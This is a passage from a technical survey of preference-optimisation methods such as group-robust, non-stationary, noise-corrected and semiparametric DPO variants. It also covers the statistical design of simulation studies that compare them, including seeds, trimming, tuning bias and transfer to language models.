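where $\mathcal L_g$ is the average DPO loss in group $g$ and the weights $\alpha_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. They call the method group robust preference optimisation (GRPO). It has nothing to do with group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning algorithm with the same initials.

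The algorithm alternates between the weights and the policy. It draws one comparison at random, from group $g$ say, computes its loss $\ell$, and updates

$$\alpha_g\leftarrow\alpha_g\exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{n}{n_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of comparisons from that group and $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one and takes a gradient step on $\theta$, multiplied by $\alpha_g n/n_g$. A group that keeps incurring high losses gains weight. The factor $n/n_g$ compensates for a small group's comparisons being drawn less often.

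The experiments use $\eta=0.5$ for the DPO version, and the smaller group supplies 20% of the data when the groups differ in size. If both weights start at one half, a single comparison from the smaller group with a loss of 0.7 raises that group's weight to 0.85. A comparison from the larger group with the same loss raises that group's weight only to 0.61, but the algorithm draws from the larger group four times as often. Ramesh and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, averaging the parameters over $T$ steps gives a worst-group loss within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the minimum.

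The testbed has eight actions and two context coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. With $m=1+a/8$, the features and true parameters are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{group 0:}\quad&\Big(m\cos\pi x_1,\ \tfrac{\sin\pi x_1}{m},\ m\cos\pi x_2,\ \tfrac{\sin\pi x_2}{m}\Big),&\omega^*=(1,3,1,3),\\ \text{group 1:}\quad&\Big(\tfrac{\sin\pi x_1}{m},\ m\cos\pi x_1,\ \tfrac{\sin\pi x_2}{m},\ m\cos\pi x_2\Big),&\omega^*=(3,1,3,1).\end{aligned}$$

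Both the features and the weights swap places between the groups, so the two swaps cancel. Multiplying out gives the same reward for both groups:

$$r^*=m\,(\cos\pi x_1+\cos\pi x_2)+\frac3m\,(\sin\pi x_1+\sin\pi x_2).$$

The groups therefore have identical preferences. They conflict only because the policy must use one parameter vector $\theta$ for both, and the vector that suits one group gives the other the wrong ratio of cosine to sine. Listing group 1's features in the same order as group 0's would remove the conflict.

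In an appendix, Ramesh and colleagues add two setups in which the groups' rewards do differ. In the "same" setup, both groups have group 0's features but keep their separate parameters. The groups prefer different actions in about a third of contexts, and the policy has to compromise because it cannot distinguish the groups. In the "flipped" setup, both features and rewards differ.

The table gives the optimality gaps of four greedy policies in the main and "same" setups. The values are calculated from the published formulas, not taken from the paper's results.

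| Policy | Main: group 0 | Main: group 1 | "Same": group 0 | "Same": group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\theta\propto(1,3,1,3)$ | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.52 |
| $\theta\propto(1,1,1,1)$ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| $\theta\propto(3,1,3,1)$ | 0.39 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Always action 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.80 |

In the main setup, always choosing action 0 is better for both groups than the even compromise between them. Action 0 is best in all but about 6% of contexts, where action 7 is best.

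Ramesh and colleagues used 300 comparisons and 20 random seeds. They tested groups of unequal size, groups of equal size whose pairs came from different distributions, and groups that differed in both respects. The baselines were ordinary DPO and IPO, and versions that weight each comparison inversely to its group's size. They plotted the higher of the two groups' validation losses and the higher of their optimality gaps.

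In the main setup, the robust methods did better on both scores in all three scenarios. Their lead over reweighting by group size was small when the groups differed only in size, since reweighting already corrects for that. It was much larger when the groups differed in both size and pairs. When the groups are equal in size, reweighting is the same as the ordinary method.

Robust IPO did less well in the same setup. When the pairs came from different distributions, it had a lower worst validation loss than ordinary IPO but a larger worst-group optimality gap, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Robust DPO still had the smallest worst-group gap.

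A group's loss is also an unreliable measure of how badly the policy serves it. Suppose the labels are noisy, and one group compares actions whose rewards differ by 0.2 while the other compares actions whose rewards differ by 3. The true reward then has an expected loss of 0.69 in the first group and 0.19 in the second, so the algorithm would keep moving weight to the first group even though the policy already served both perfectly. Ramesh and colleagues remove the noise by labelling the higher-reward action as the winner, but at any moderate $\theta$ a pair of similar actions still has a higher loss than a pair of very different ones. They also warn that the worst-case objective can reduce average performance, and offer a mixture of the worst-group and average losses as an alternative.

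### A parameter that rotates over time

Preferences can also change while a dataset is being collected. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), which gives old comparisons less weight. If comparison $i$ dates from step $t_i$ and the policy will be used at step $T$, the loss is

$$-\sum_i\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x_i,a_i^w,a_i^l)\big),$$

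where $h_\theta$ is the difference in implicit reward between winner and loser. At $\gamma=0.9$, a comparison made ten steps before the newest has about a third of the newest one's weight. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

The simulation extends Li and colleagues' feature map to four context coordinates and 16 actions, giving eight features. It uses 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps and 100 test pairs at step 101. The true parameter is $(1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0)$ up to step 33, rotates during the next 33 steps, and is $(0,1,0,1,0,1,0,1)$ from step 67. The reward changes from $k\sum_j\cos\pi x_j$ to $\frac1k\sum_j\sin\pi x_j$, where $k=a+1$ runs from 1 to 16.

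The size of the rewards varies even though the length of the parameter stays fixed. The cosine features are multiplied by up to 16, and the sine features by at most 1. The next table gives calculations from these formulas, comparing $k=5$ with $k=12$ as an example. The calculations use typical absolute values of 1.15 for the sum of cosines and 2.55 for the sum of sines.

| | Steps 1–33 | Steps 67–100 |
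|---|---|---|
| Better of two actions | depends on the context | always the lower-numbered one |
| Reward difference, $k=5$ against $k=12$ | 8.0 | 0.30 |
| Chance that the better one wins | over 99.9% | 57% |
| Average chance over all pairs | about 90% | about 61% |

The drift therefore replaces nearly certain labels with nearly random ones. Ordinary DPO trains on old comparisons that are both out of date and much less noisy than the new ones. An experimenter could separate these effects by moving the weight from the cosines of two context coordinates to the cosines of the other two, which would still change the preferences but keep the label noise the same.

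Son and colleagues compared NS-DPO with ordinary DPO and with SW-DPO, which uses only the comparisons in a recent window. They measured reward accuracy, averaged over ten seeds. Both methods that allow for drift clearly beat ordinary DPO. SW-DPO eventually reached about the same accuracy as NS-DPO but needed more training steps. It worked best with a window of about 33 steps, the length of the final stable period, which a developer would not know in advance. With a window of 10 steps, it trained more slowly, and windows longer than the stable period reduced accuracy because they included conflicting preferences.

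NS-DPO was less sensitive to its setting, $\gamma$, and its accuracy was above 80% for every tested value from 0.5 to 0.97. This accuracy must have been measured against the true order of each pair, because even the true parameter would agree with only about 61% of labels sampled after the drift.

By that standard, a rule that always prefers the lower-numbered action scores 100%. The test is hard because the old preferences have to be removed. If a fitted parameter puts one tenth as much weight on the cosines as on the sines, its accuracy drops to roughly 70%, because the cosine features vary much more between actions. The greedy policy based on that parameter would still choose the best action in roughly 85% of contexts. Reward accuracy counts every pair, including pairs of poor actions the policy would never choose.

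For log-linear policies, Son and colleagues prove that the optimality gap is at most of order

$$d\,\sqrt{B_T}\;n^{-1/4},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $B_T$ is the total distance that the true parameter moves. The proof assumes that every step contributes data, so $n$ grows with $T$. Discounting leaves only the last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps or so with much influence. Leaving out the dimension, this causes an estimation error of order $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$. The movement of the parameter during those steps adds an error of order $B_T/(T(1-\gamma))$. The theorem sets $1-\gamma=\sqrt{B_T/(dT)}$, which makes the first error of order $T^{-1/4}$ and the second of order $T^{-1/2}$. If the same bound also holds for other values of $\gamma$, setting $1-\gamma$ to $(B_T/T)^{2/3}$ would balance the two errors and improve the rate to $n^{-1/3}$.

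In the simulation the parameter has length 2 and turns through a right angle, so $B_T\approx\pi$ and the theorem's formula gives $\gamma\approx0.94$. That value lies within the range that worked, but the range is so wide that this only weakly supports the formula. The simulation does not vary the length of the history, so it does not test the rate.

### Labels flipped at random

A simpler kind of imperfect rater follows the Bradley–Terry model but records the wrong winner with probability $\varepsilon$. If the better action should win with probability $p$, it then wins with probability

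$$\tilde p=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p .$$

For $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$, the better action still wins more than half the time, but a logistic fit misestimates how much better it is. The error is proportionally larger for large reward differences.

This matters whenever features trade off against each other. In the earlier example, answers earn two points per correct fact and lose one per hundred words. If half the comparisons differ by one fact, the other half differ by a hundred words, and raters record the wrong winner 20% of the time, the weights fitted with unlimited data are 0.99 and −0.57 instead of 2 and −1. Shrinking both weights by the same factor would not change the ranking of any answers, but here the weight on facts shrinks more. A fact is then worth 173 words instead of 200, so adding a fact that takes 190 words to state lowers the fitted reward when it should raise it.

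If $\varepsilon$ is known, the loss can be corrected. Let $\ell_+$ be the DPO loss for the recorded label and $\ell_-$ the loss for the opposite label. The corrected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell_+-\varepsilon\,\ell_-}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the clean label, but its variance is higher. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a pair with nearly equal rewards needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2=2.8$ times as many labels for the same precision, and the factor is larger for pairs with a larger reward gap.

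Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) developed a version of DPO for labels flipped in this way. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues point out that it requires knowing $\varepsilon$ (*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). An experimenter knows $\varepsilon$ because they set it, but a developer has to estimate it. In the example, a learner who assumes a flip rate of 10% when the true rate is 20% values a fact at 180 words, which corrects only about a quarter of the error.

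### Guarding against the worst distribution

Distributionally robust methods do not need a model of the raters' mistakes. They assume only that the data met in use will resemble the training data, and minimise the loss under the worst distribution within a distance $\rho$:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_{P}\big[\ell(\theta)\big].$$

Here $P_0$ is the distribution of the training data and $\ell$ is the DPO loss on one comparison. Xu and colleagues measure the distance $D$ by KL divergence in one method and in another by Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far the comparisons themselves would have to change. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, which measures how much probability has to move, and treats two-stage RLHF as well as DPO.

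The worst case under total variation is easy to find. In a batch of ten comparisons with $\rho=0.1$, all the weight on the lowest-loss comparison moves to the highest-loss one. The highest-loss comparison then counts double, which helps if it represents a kind of prompt that will be more common in use than in the data.

The comparison with the highest loss may be mislabelled. If a model correctly gives the better action a 96% chance of winning, its loss is 0.04 when the label is right and 3.2 when the label is wrong. A distributionally robust method would give such an error more weight, while a method designed for flipped labels is meant to cancel its effect. GRPO is less sensitive to single errors because it can raise the weight of a comparison only by raising the weight of its whole group.

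Xu and colleagues prove that, for log-linear policies, the error in the robust policy's parameters shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. Mandal and colleagues bound the excess robust loss, which for linear rewards shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, up to logarithmic factors. These rates are consistent because, near the minimum of a strongly convex loss, the parameter error scales as the square root of the excess loss.

Both papers report experiments on language models. When the policy class is realisable and data are plentiful, the mix of comparisons does not affect DPO's solution. A linear testbed should therefore show a benefit only if data are scarce, the model is misspecified, or the preferences themselves change.

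Another approach treats disagreement as error relative to one ideal set of preferences. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a learner gets one label from each of $M$ sources in each of $K$ rounds. Each source's preference probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most $D$ over all rounds. The paper gives an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+D$ and proves that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can cause regret of order $D\sqrt K$. For $K=10{,}000$, $M=4$ and $D=50$, with constants set to 1, the algorithm's bound is 100 and the pooling expression is 5,000. Adding sources shrinks the $\sqrt{K/M}$ term by averaging out random noise, but it does not remove a bias that the sources share.

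### Raters who do not follow the logistic rule

The Bradley–Terry model also fixes how the chance of winning depends on the reward difference. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, allows this function, called the link, to be any increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The simulation uses

$$P(a\succ a'\mid x)=\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u-s)\big)+\tfrac12\sigma\big(4(u+s)\big),$$

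where $u$ is the reward difference and $s$ measures the departure from the logistic rule. At $s=0$ the rule is exactly logistic. A positive $s$ could represent raters who favour the answer shown first in half the comparisons and the answer shown second in the other half.

| Reward difference | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better action wins, $s=0$ | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
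| Better action wins, $s=1.5$ | 51% | 56% | 75% | 94% |

These calculated values show that at $s=1.5$, raters hardly notice small differences but reliably notice large ones. DPO fits a logistic curve to such labels and gets the relative sizes of the rewards wrong. For example, suppose three actions have rewards 3, 1 and 0, every pair appears equally often, and data are unlimited. The reward gap between the first two actions is twice the gap between the last two, but in DPO's implicit rewards it is almost ten times as large.

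The logistic fit still orders the three actions correctly. With a separate score for each action, it matches each action's total number of wins. If every pair appears equally often, a better action wins more comparisons under any increasing link that treats the two positions alike. A wrong link can therefore reverse the order only if some pairs appear more often than others or if actions and contexts share parameters.

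Kallus tests the case with shared parameters. Each context consists of 20 Gaussian numbers, there are ten actions, and the policy is a neural network with two hidden layers. The true reward is ten times the log-probability ratio between another such network and the uniform reference policy. The testbed is nonlinear, but the policy class contains the optimal policy, so the link is the only misspecification. Each of 1,000 repetitions uses 1,000 comparisons. Kallus compares the policies' true rewards at a fixed KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference, because the scale of the reward can't be identified when the link is unknown.

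Kallus compares DPO with three methods that do not assume the link:

- PSPO estimates an increasing link together with the policy.
- OSPO estimates the chance of winning at each score difference by smoothing nearby labels, and uses this estimate in place of the logistic curve.
- RSPO ranks comparisons against each other, so that pairs the first action won get higher score differences than pairs it lost.

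All four methods did well at $s=0$. DPO's reward fell as $s$ grew. RSPO tolerated small departures from $s=0$ but also got worse, because the implementation replaces exact ranking with a logistic loss. PSPO's reward was lower but barely changed with $s$, and OSPO did best at every $s$.

As in the drift experiment, the labels become noisier as $s$ grows. Comparing DPO with PSPO partly separates the effect of this noise from that of a wrong link, because PSPO does not assume a logistic link and should lose reward mainly through the noise. PSPO's reward fell only slightly, which Kallus attributes to the noise. DPO's larger decline therefore comes mostly from assuming the wrong link.

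### Preferences that no reward explains

In Kallus's simulation a true reward still exists. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from any reward that the Bradley–Terry model could use. Let $f(a,a')$ be the log-odds that $a$ beats $a'$. Under the Bradley–Terry model these log-odds are differences of rewards, so they cancel around any three actions. The amount left over is the curl:

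$$\operatorname{curl}=f(a_1,a_2)+f(a_2,a_3)+f(a_3,a_1).$$

Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl, $\mathcal I$, as the average squared curl over random triples of actions. They prove that $\mathcal I=0$ exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. When it does not, a sufficiently flexible policy can bring DPO's loss to within $\mathcal I/24$ of the loss of a predictor that can fit each pair separately. If no preference is too close to certain and the model's scores are bounded, this excess loss is also at least a positive multiple of $\mathcal I$. A larger network can remove the failures from restricted policy classes that Gopalan and colleagues study, but it cannot remove this excess.

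The example with rewards 3, 1 and 0 and $s=1.5$ shows that $\mathcal I$ does not measure how bad the policy is. The log-odds are 2.76 for the first action against the second, 0.24 for the second against the third, and 6.69 for the first against the third. The first two do not add up to the third, yet the actions have a clear order and DPO recovers it. If both actions in each pair are drawn uniformly, $\mathcal I$ is about 3.0, which allows an excess loss of up to 0.13, but the actual excess is 0.006.

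Now suppose the preferences among the three actions form a cycle, in which each action beats the next 70% of the time. $\mathcal I$ is only 1.4, but the excess loss is 0.055, close to the upper bound of 0.060. Each action wins as often as it loses, so DPO gives them all the same implicit reward and returns the reference policy, no matter how many labels it gets.

A testbed for cyclic preferences would also need a different score, because the optimality gap requires a true reward and cyclic preferences have none. Wills and colleagues use the share of preferences for which the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, with half credit for ties. In the cycle, a predictor that treats each pair separately scores 70% on comparisons between different actions, the best possible ranking scores 57%, and DPO's three-way tie scores 50%.

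## How much one simulation result can carry

Li and colleagues report an average gap of 0.0865 for DPO and 0.0688 for RMB-PO in the linear bandit with shared features. Whether this difference of about 0.018 is evidence about the two methods depends on what the score measures, how much it varies between runs, how thoroughly the experimenter trained each method, and who chose the problem.

Statisticians also test methods on simulated data and have faced the same questions for decades. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, stress that a simulation is an experiment, so its results are estimates with error. The Monte Carlo standard error measures this uncertainty, and is $s/\sqrt n$ for an average over $n$ runs with standard deviation $s$. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulations from one volume of a medical statistics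 journal, and 93 did not mention the Monte Carlo standard error. Of the 87 that stated the number of runs, only four gave a reason for that number.

### The score can decide the winner

At $x=0.5$, the four actions of the trigonometric bandit have rewards of 2, 1, 0.667 and 0.5. The table gives scores for three softmax policies in that context, with a uniform reference policy. Each policy multiplies the rewards by its scale before applying the softmax. All values are calculated for this example and do not come from a cited study.

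| Policy | Reward accuracy | Plain gap | Regularised gap, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards, scale 1 | 100% | 0.57 | 0 |
| True rewards, scale 100 | 100% | 0 | 0.62 |
| Three worse actions in reverse order, scale 100 | 50% | 0 | 0.62 |

Reward accuracy depends only on the order of the actions, so it is the same for a policy that picks the best action 54% of the time and one that always picks it. The third policy also always picks the best action, but its accuracy is only 50%. The regularised gap ranks the first two policies in the opposite order from the plain gap, because the policy at scale 1 is the exact optimum for $\beta=1$.

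These scores are all valid, but they support different claims. Son and colleagues report high accuracy after a drift in preferences, which shows that the method has learned the new order but not how much reward the policy earns.

The same problem affects larger benchmarks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that the ranking of algorithms on Atari video games changed with the summary statistic. On a smaller set of these games, an algorithm called DER had looked worse than its rival CURL. When they scored DER by CURL's evaluation protocol, it came out far above CURL's published result. (They also use "optimality gap" for something else, the amount by which scores fall short of a chosen target.)

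### How many runs a small difference needs

We can estimate the spread of Li and colleagues' gaps from the reward formula. With shared features, the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the threshold. If that error is approximately normal, the standard deviation of the gap is $\sqrt2$ times its mean, or about 0.11 here. An average over ten runs has a standard error of 0.035, which is twice the difference between DPO and RMB-PO.

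To detect a true difference $\Delta$ between two methods with independent runs, an experimenter needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, works with a standard deviation of 0.05. A gain of five percentage points then takes 16 seeds per method, and a gain of two points takes 99. For the difference of 0.018 in the bandit, the formula gives about 600.

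Pairing can sharply reduce the number of runs needed. If both methods train on the same simulated labels, an unlucky dataset hurts both, and much of the noise cancels in the difference. With a correlation of $r$ between the two methods' gaps, the required number of runs is multiplied by $1-r$. At $r=0.95$, about 30 paired runs would give the same precision as 600 independent ones. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) treats this as the classical paired experiment, with the seed as the unit of comparison.

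Li and colleagues use the same ten seeds for every method. If each seed also produces the same labels, the methods' results should be highly correlated across seeds, because label noise affects the three exact solutions in the same way. The difference of 0.018 could therefore be reliable, but checking this would require the difference within each of the ten seeds.

Using the same seed does not guarantee the same data. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes two learners with networks of different sizes, where one random number generator is used for both the learner and the problem. Initialising the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two learners start in different situations. Separate generators for the learner and the problem prevent this.

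With very few runs, even the estimate of the spread is unreliable. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, compares results from three and 20 seeds. On two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 did not.

### Data, problem and solver vary separately

A new seed can redraw the labelled data, the problem itself or the solver's starting point. Suppose an experimenter draws $P$ problems, $D$ datasets for each problem and $S$ solver starts for each dataset. The standard error of the overall average is then

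$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{problem}}^2}{P}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{data}}^2}{PD}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{solver}}^2}{PDS}}.$$

This example uses illustrative standard deviations of 0.05 between problems and 0.10 between datasets, and a solver that always starts at the same point. The standard error is 0.050 with 1,000 datasets from a single problem, but falls to 0.006 if the same number of runs is spread over 100 problems with ten datasets each.

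In Li and colleagues' linear experiments, each seed redraws the 20 comparisons and perhaps the policy's starting point, but $\omega^*$ is always $(1,2)$. Running more seeds would give a more precise average result for that value of $\omega^*$ but no information about other values.

The result could depend heavily on the choice of parameter. DPO probably stopped early, while still moving towards $(1,1)$. If so, its direction was wrong for $\omega^*=(1,2)$ but would be exactly right for $\omega^*=(1,1)$, where the same unfinished run would put the threshold in almost the right place.

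*Pointwise or Pairwise* compares the methods on eight randomly drawn problems. Without a nuisance reward, the pointwise method won on all eight at every positive $q$. If neither method had an advantage, the chance of it winning all eight at any one value of $q$ would be 1 in 256. Eight problems are enough to establish the sign of an effect, but not to show how much its size varies.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) measures how much a fixed set of problems limits precision. It compares a network with memory to one without on 64 grid mazes. Estimating the difference between them to within five percentage points takes 21 seeds for those mazes, but 178 if the claim extends to new mazes. No number of seeds is enough to estimate the performance of the network without memory alone that precisely on new mazes, because 64 mazes are too few.

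### What trimming removes

Li and colleagues exclude the best and worst of their ten runs and average the other eight to make the result more robust. If nine runs had a gap of 0.05 and one had a gap of 0.59, the ordinary average would be 0.104 and the trimmed average 0.05. The trimmed average describes a typical run better but leaves out the one run in ten that learned nothing useful.

A method that fails in 10% of runs has a 74% chance of failing at most once in ten runs, in which case trimming the worst run removes any sign of failure. A method that fails twice as often would more often still have a failure in its average after trimming, so trimming can also exaggerate the difference between two methods.

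Trimming lowers the average even when no run fails outright, because gaps are never negative and a few are much larger than the rest. If the gap is the square of a normal error, dropping the best and worst of ten runs reduces the expected average by about 23%. Trimming each method separately may also remove different seeds, so the remaining runs are no longer fully paired.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend a stronger form of trimming, the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of all runs. They use it mainly to summarise many tasks at once, where a few extreme scores would otherwise dominate. Patterson and colleagues agree with that use but warn against using the interquartile mean for a single task. In one of their examples, a widely used algorithm fails badly in about 5% of runs. A set of ten runs would contain no failures about 60% of the time, and the interquartile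 mean would usually drop any that did occur.

Runs without a valid solution raise the same concern. In Li and colleagues' bandit, at least 1% of datasets have no finite logistic fit, so a study with 1,000 seeds would contain ten or more such datasets. Morris and colleagues advise first reporting how often a method fails to produce an estimate, since such failures probably depend on the data. Ten seeds take little space to list in full, so trimming is hard to justify in a testbed this small.

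### An exact solver against an unfinished one

A learned policy's gap comes from both scarce labels and incomplete training. Li and colleagues fit the reward model with a convex solver, which removes its training error, but they train the policies with AdaGrad, so training error can remain there. DPO therefore relies on gradient steps for its entire fit, while the reward-based methods use them only after the solver has found the reward model's exact fit to the labels.

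Giving every method the same number of gradient steps does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the objectives differ in how quickly their gradients respond to mistakes. To compare objectives, an experimenter should train each method until its own objective stops improving, then report the remaining gap to the optimum. To compare methods under a limited budget, the experimenter should plot that gap against the number of steps, and the conclusion then applies to each method together with its optimiser.

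Unfinished training acts like a stronger KL penalty, and with 20 noisy labels, a stronger penalty might reduce the regularised gap. The direction of the bias is therefore hard to guess without running the solver longer.

Tuning introduces another asymmetry. Li and colleagues set $\beta=0.01$ for every method, which treats the methods equally only if that value suits them all equally well. Nika and colleagues' bounds suggest it may not, since DPO's best $\beta$ depends on the sample size, while RLHF can use a value near zero.

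Tuning $\beta$ for only one method is worse, because that method benefits from luck as well as from a setting that suits the problem. Suppose ten values of $\beta$ are equally good, and the experimenter tests each on fresh data and reports the lowest average gap. If the averages are normally distributed, the lowest of ten is about 1.5 standard errors below the true value. With the standard error of 0.035 estimated above, the method would appear to improve by roughly 0.05 without any real improvement, which is three times the reported difference between DPO and RMB-PO.

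Patterson and colleagues recommend testing the same number of settings for every method, choosing among them with one group of seeds, and reporting results from new seeds. Their re-examination of a well-known comparison shows how much tuning can matter. The 2018 paper on soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for controlling simulated robots, reported from five runs that SAC outperformed an older method, DDPG. Patterson and colleagues tuned DDPG's settings and used 30 runs. When neither method began with random exploration, DDPG was competitive with SAC on the task they tested and probably better.

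In a testbed, an experimenter can also tune $\beta$ on the true gap, which a developer never sees. This is acceptable for measuring how well each method could perform, as long as the experimenter tunes every method this way. But the result is weak evidence of how well a method would perform with a $\beta$ chosen from the labels alone.

### When the designer of a method picks the problem

In most of the simulations in the preceding sections, the people who proposed a method also built the problem it was tested on. For *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a prediction method with no expected advantage and compared it with established methods under a plan they had registered in advance. They then showed that questionable choices in design and reporting could easily make it look superior. According to *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025), simulation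 studies tend to favour new methods because researchers are under pressure to show them in the best light. It proposes neutral benchmarks that accumulate over time.

A hand-picked problem is well justified when a method is meant to correct one specific fault, because a problem that contains only that fault gives the clearest test. Patterson and colleagues recommend such diagnostic problems and quote Hooker's 1995 comparison with engineers, who would learn little from competitions between complete bridges and rely partly on controlled tests of materials.

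The defence applies to the claim that a mechanism exists, not to the claim that a method is generally better. Even for the narrower claim, one working setting is enough to show that a new method can avoid a failure, but showing that the old method cannot avoid it requires a search over its settings or a proof. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO returns the uniform policy at every $\beta$ in their three-action example, so no tuning could prevent the failure.

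Four practices make a hand-picked problem more informative:

- **A family of problems.** Drawing $\omega^*$ at random, or varying it over a grid, shows how much the result depends on the original choice. Morris and colleagues prefer varying several factors together, because the effect of one may depend on another. Random problems are not automatically realistic, though, and Patterson and colleagues advise caution with them.
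- **A parameter that switches the effect off.** The nuisance reward $b$ in *Pointwise or Pairwise* and the departure $s$ from the logistic rule in Kallus's simulation can both be set to zero. If a method's advantage remains when the cause is gone, something else produces it.
- **A reported case where the method should not help.** With balanced data, for example, Gopalan and colleagues found that AuxDPO's lead over DPO nearly disappeared.
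- **Released code.** Li and colleagues and Son and colleagues both publish theirs, so a reader can change the true parameter or the solver and rerun the comparison.

Changing the method and changing the problem test different things. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 in NS-DPO, for example, checks the code, because the result should match ordinary DPO. Keeping $\gamma$ below 1 and removing the drift instead shows how much discounting hurts performance when preferences are stable, since it gives less weight to older comparisons that are still useful. Son and colleagues report that NS-DPO still matches DPO in this setting.

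The table applies these checks to the simulations in four studies.

| Check | Li and colleagues | *Pointwise or Pairwise* | Son and colleagues | Ramesh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Plain gap | Plain gap | Reward accuracy | Worst group's loss and plain gap |
| Problems | One fixed parameter in the linear bandit | Eight random problems | One fixed path of drift | Fixed parameters in three setups |
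| Repetitions | Ten seeds, best and worst dropped | 20 datasets per problem | Ten seeds | 20 seeds |
| Fitting | Exact for the reward, AdaGrad for the policies | Least squares for both methods | Gradient training | Alternating updates of group weights and policy |
| Case with little or no expected gain | Shared features; the reported gain points to the solver | No nuisance reward; the pairwise method does worse | No drift; NS-DPO matches DPO | Groups differing only in size; small lead over reweighting |
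| Best-supported claim | Reward-based methods do better with mismatched features | The sign of each predicted effect | Discounting helps after this particular drift | Robust weighting helps when two groups must share one parameter vector |

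## Whether the results hold in language models

A language model differs from the testbeds in several ways, and each difference puts a particular testbed result in doubt.

A language model's features usually change during training, so fitting DPO or a reward model is no longer a convex regression. The exact solutions of DPO and two-stage RLHF may then differ, and error rates that depend on the number of features may no longer hold.

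A language model's possible actions are all the texts it could write. With four actions and a uniform reference policy, moving all probability to the best action gives a KL divergence of 1.39 and a penalty of 0.14 reward points at $\beta=0.1$. For an answer with reference probability $10^{-30}$, the divergence is 69 and the penalty is 6.9 points. A language model trained with this penalty may therefore stay far from the policy that maximises reward alone, however good its data. Tabular results on coverage are also in doubt, because no dataset can include more than a tiny share of the possible answers.

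PPO has to sample answers, which adds noise. The reward-based methods of Li and colleagues sum over every action, so their advantage over DPO came from a policy stage without that noise.

Language models also write one token at a time, so the policy has to judge unfinished answers. Shi and colleagues give the target for a token $y_t$ as $q^*(y_t)=r^*$ if it ends the answer, and otherwise as

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\exp\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big),$$

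where $s$ is the next token. Suppose one opening leads to rewards of 2 and 0 equally often under the reference policy, and another always leads to a reward of 1. At $\beta=1$ the first opening has a target of 1.43 and the second a target of 1, although their average rewards are equal. At $\beta=0.1$ the first target rises to 1.93. The policy's target therefore depends on $\beta$ and on what the reference model would write next, while the reward model's does not, so the equivalence found with shared features may not carry over.

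Finally, nobody knows the true reward in language models, so evaluators use reward accuracy, benchmark scores or a judge's verdicts instead of the optimality gap. A method can improve on these measures without increasing the true reward.

### Five papers that tried both

Five of the papers with simulations in the preceding sections also trained language models. The table shows where each paper's labels came from and whether its methods ranked in the same order as in its bandit simulations.

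| Paper | Language model | Source of training labels | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramesh and colleagues | Gemma-2B | Survey answers from five countries | Yes |
| Son and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | Reward models, or blended survey answers | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues, offline | Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Flan-T5-XL | Exam answer key | Yes |
| Mei and colleagues, online | PaLM 2-XXS, Zephyr-7B | Other models | Yes for PaLM 2; nearly a tie for Zephyr |
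| Gopalan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B | Answer key, benchmark pairs and AI ratings | Yes |
| *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* | GPT-2 Large, Pythia-2.8B | Sentiment classifier; people | Yes |

Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,554 survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. They trained on data from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. They counted the most popular answer in a country as the winner and a random other answer as the loser. Over five seeds, the group-robust version of IPO had a lower worst-country loss and a higher worst-country accuracy than ordinary IPO.

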